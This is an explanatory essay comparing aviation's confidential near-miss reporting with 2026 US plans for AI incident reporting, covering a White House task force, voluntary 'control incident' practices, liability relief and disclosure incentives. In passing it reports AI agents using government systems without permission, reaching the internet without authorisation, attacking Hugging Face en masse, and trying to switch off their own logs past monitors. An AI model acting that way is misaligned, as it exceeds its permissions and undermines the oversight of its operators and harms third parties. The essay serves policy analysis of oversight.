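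Aviation keeps many near misses confidential but makes accidents public. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an investigative agency independent of the FAA, of any accident and of certain serious incidents. The NTSB publishes its findings and names the airline. Plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use its conclusions as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts.

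### Whether the reports made flying safer

US airlines became much safer while these schemes were running. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint FAA and industry group that chooses safety measures, says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. But the airlines began pooling their data only in 2007, so pooling cannot explain most of that fall. Airlines were also installing better collision and terrain warnings, and aircraft and training were improving. Nearly every large US airline could join the schemes, so there is no good comparison group.

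Crashes are also too rare to show quickly whether a scheme works. If an industry averages one fatal crash every two years, it has about an 8 per cent chance of going five years without one even if safety has not improved. Researchers cannot simply count the reports NASA receives either, because a rise may mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. The study did not test the reporting schemes, but it suggests that airlines learn from a near miss only if somebody recognises it as one.

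Having safety data is not enough to prevent accidents. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other there, including 85 when they were very close. The data existed before the crash, but the FAA had not acted on it.

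The case for confidential reporting in aviation is therefore reasonable but unproven. Its strongest part is the narrower claim that people report far more when the recipient can't punish them, since few pilots would volunteer an undetected mistake to the agency that licenses them.

### The demand of October 2026

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up at the end of September, took a harsher tone with AI developers. On 9 October, after Anthropic admitted that its models had used government systems without permission, the task force said developers had to disclose and fix such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites Axios' report that the task force called this a national security obligation. The task force named no penalties or means of enforcement in its statement.

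Six days later the task force adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

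A demand from the White House can still influence a company that wants government contracts, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the administration is willing to retaliate. But developers don't know what they must report, how soon, or what penalty to expect for concealment. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that after the task force's meeting on 12 November the administration had not announced a mandatory reporting requirement.

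Congress had not created one either, and the AI Incident Reporting Act had not become law by late November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Voluntary practices for control incidents and near misses

On 16 October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review summarises the document, which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

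The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implied limits, or the operator's ability to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so if an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page, the practices do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

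This definition is much broader than California's. As Hoefer points out, an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, so the attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify even though nobody was hurt. The unauthorised internet access by agents that OpenAI's team saw in late May might also count as an incident, rather than only as a near miss. That would depend on whether the agents' actions were "significant", which the company would judge for itself.

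The practices ask developers to make any legally required reports first, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as list the systems it entered. Developers are also asked to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and to share lessons with other developers and with the companies that supply tests and infrastructure.

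Following the practices could delay a model. Under them, a developer that has had an incident should pause similar agents, rebuild its systems from verified copies and, before restarting, check that its new controls would have caught the problem. A careful firm would lose working time relative to a careless rival. The difference may shrink if courts come to treat the practices as the standard of reasonable care, which the lawyers writing in National Law Review think likely.

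The same lawyers note that the practices do not mention legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. They advise companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve it. This is sensible advice for one company, but it could keep the explanation of what went wrong, which is the most useful part of an investigation, out of the reports that other developers need.

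NIST is in some ways a good counterpart to NASA, since it has technical staff and does not regulate companies. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating AI developers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's four leaders. Developers would probably want a binding promise that reports sent to NIST will not reach the FTC, much as pilots needed NASA as an intermediary between them and the FAA.

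### Whom the liability proposal would protect

The task force recommended at its November meeting that federal agencies treat companies more leniently after cybersecurity incidents. News reports differ on which companies the task force meant.

According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg story, the federal plan aimed to get AI companies to report serious incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the standards that agencies use to decide when to act against a company might be outdated and might deter companies from sharing information. The task force asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer.

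Reuters' report, which CNA carried, distinguishes between AI developers and the victims of attacks. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The group also discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) and *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) make the same distinction, but both draw on Reuters and so add no independent support.

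The clearest evidence comes from Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, which reports that the task force was encouraging regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Geller quotes the task force's explanation, which refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". This phrase describes the victim of an attack rather than the developer of the agent that carried it out.

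The relief therefore seems mainly for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. In July it would have helped Hugging Face but not OpenAI. An AI developer could benefit if somebody used AI to break into its systems, which may be why Bloomberg mentioned AI companies.

In October the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The recommendation is less of a reversal than Bloomberg suggested, because regulators can spare the victim of an attack and still pursue the developer responsible.

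The proposal would make little direct difference to a developer deciding whether to disclose. It might make concealment riskier, because victims who no longer fear punishment would report more attacks, and investigators could trace some of those attacks to a developer that had stayed silent.

Even the victims would get limited protection, because a federal agency that decides not to act cannot stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) reports that, according to legal experts, plaintiffs could sue the company that created a rogue agent, the company that deployed it, or the company it breached. Business leaders have not agreed on who should pay. The chief executive of Kraft Heinz wanted the creators of AI models to take much more responsibility, while the head of UPS said she would feel very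 responsible if something happened to her company's data.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share information about digital threats with each other or with the government. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, credits the law's liability and antitrust protections with persuading companies to share information they would once have kept to themselves. The law protects companies from lawsuits over the act of sharing, whereas NASA's scheme also spares pilots the penalty for the mistake they report. A developer that told the government about its agent's break-in would still face claims over the break-in.

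Even this narrower protection was in doubt, because Congress had extended the law only until early December 2026, as IBTimes UK reported. FDD (2026), another security think tank, warned in July that companies would hesitate to share information about model behaviour and newly found vulnerabilities with the government if doing so created liability, antitrust or reputational risk.

### Sending different information to different readers

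Under Kolt and colleagues' 2024 proposal, only government would see the most sensitive details, and the rest would go to experts and to developers that also report. The table compares the proposal with aviation's schemes and the October practices.

| Scheme | What people report | Who receives it | What competitors learn | Protection for those who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Mistakes and hazards | NASA | The account, without names | FAA waives penalties for many honest mistakes |
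| Airlines' pooled data | Flight data and staff reports | MITRE | Industry averages and patterns | FAA does not use the pool to punish |
| Kolt and colleagues' proposal | Development details, risks, harms and safeguards | Government; some reports also go to developers and experts | Risks, harms and safeguards, if they also report | Development details stay with government |
| October 2026 practices | Control incidents and near misses | NIST and the NSA | Lessons that the developer chooses to share | No mention of legal privilege |

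The federal plan includes the first half of Kolt and colleagues' proposal, a place in government to send sensitive reports. It is weaker on the second half, sharing the lessons from those reports. The practices rely on the reporting firm to pass lessons on, whereas NASA does this itself in aviation. A developer that never reports anything can also still benefit from the lessons that others share.

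In the two-firm game, confidential reporting could reduce the penalty needed to make firms disclose. A firm that disclosed publicly and alone lost 3, so disclosure was its best choice whatever its rival did only if the expected penalty for concealment exceeded 3. Suppose it can instead file with a body that hides its name and passes on the lesson. Filing costs 0.5 in staff time, and each firm gains 1 from reading the other's report, whether or not it files its own. Silence is then better by only 0.5 whatever the rival does, so an expected penalty just above 0.5 is enough. If the authorities catch one concealment in ten, the necessary fine falls from just over 30 to just over 5. A safe harbour worth a little more than 0.5 would work equally well.

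Hiding the firm's identity would be much harder in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide an airline's identity by removing its name from a report of a missed altitude, because thousands of flights have similar problems. A report that hundreds of agents had attacked a well-known model-hosting site would point to one of perhaps six companies, and engineers at the others could probably guess which. Removing enough detail to prevent this might also remove what other firms could learn from the report. Routine near misses, such as a monitor blocking an agent's attempt to switch off its log, would be easier to disguise.

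NASA also accepts reports from individuals without their employer's approval. An AI scheme could do the same for engineers, and such a scheme might have brought OpenAI's May observations to light before the July attack. The state laws protect certain employees who report serious dangers, but an engineer may hesitate to call what looks like an odd log entry a serious danger.

### What confidentiality takes away

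If reports stay confidential, customers cannot use them to choose a safer product. Suppose two developers run the same number of agents under similar monitoring, and one has 5 control incidents a year while the other has 50. If both report only to NIST, a bank choosing between them cannot see the difference. The safer developer gets no extra sales from its precautions, and the other has less reason to improve. In the game, two firms that both file confidentially gain 0.5 each instead of the 2 each they would get from open disclosure, partly because buyers cannot see the reports.

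This matters less for airlines, which seldom advertise themselves as safer than their competitors and whose crashes are public. AI developers, however, compete partly on trust. A regulator could publish each developer's incident rate and keep the technical accounts confidential, but that would give developers a reason to report less. The NTSB's approach of publishing in full once an outsider is harmed avoids some of that problem, because serious harm is harder to hide.

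A safe harbour can also excuse negligence. Suppose a hospital could cut its yearly chance of a serious breach from 20 to 5 per cent by spending $1 million on better security. A breach would cost it $4 million in repairs and another $4 million in penalties, so the upgrade would save $1.2 million a year on average and be worth buying. If regulators waived the penalties, the upgrade would save only $600,000, and the hospital would be better off taking the risk. Patients would then be in more danger, even if the hospital reported every breach.

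Aviation limits this problem by denying the waiver for deliberate violations and incompetence, and to anyone with a recent violation. A safe harbour for AI developers with similar limits might protect a company that reported an unexpected escape within days, but not one that had removed a safeguard to save time or ignored an earlier warning of the same fault. Somebody outside the company would have to establish which had happened. NASA's analysts usually do not need an investigation because a pilot's mistake is short and easy to describe, but METR and Redwood Research had to examine the conduct of about 1,200 agents to explain the attack on Hugging Face.
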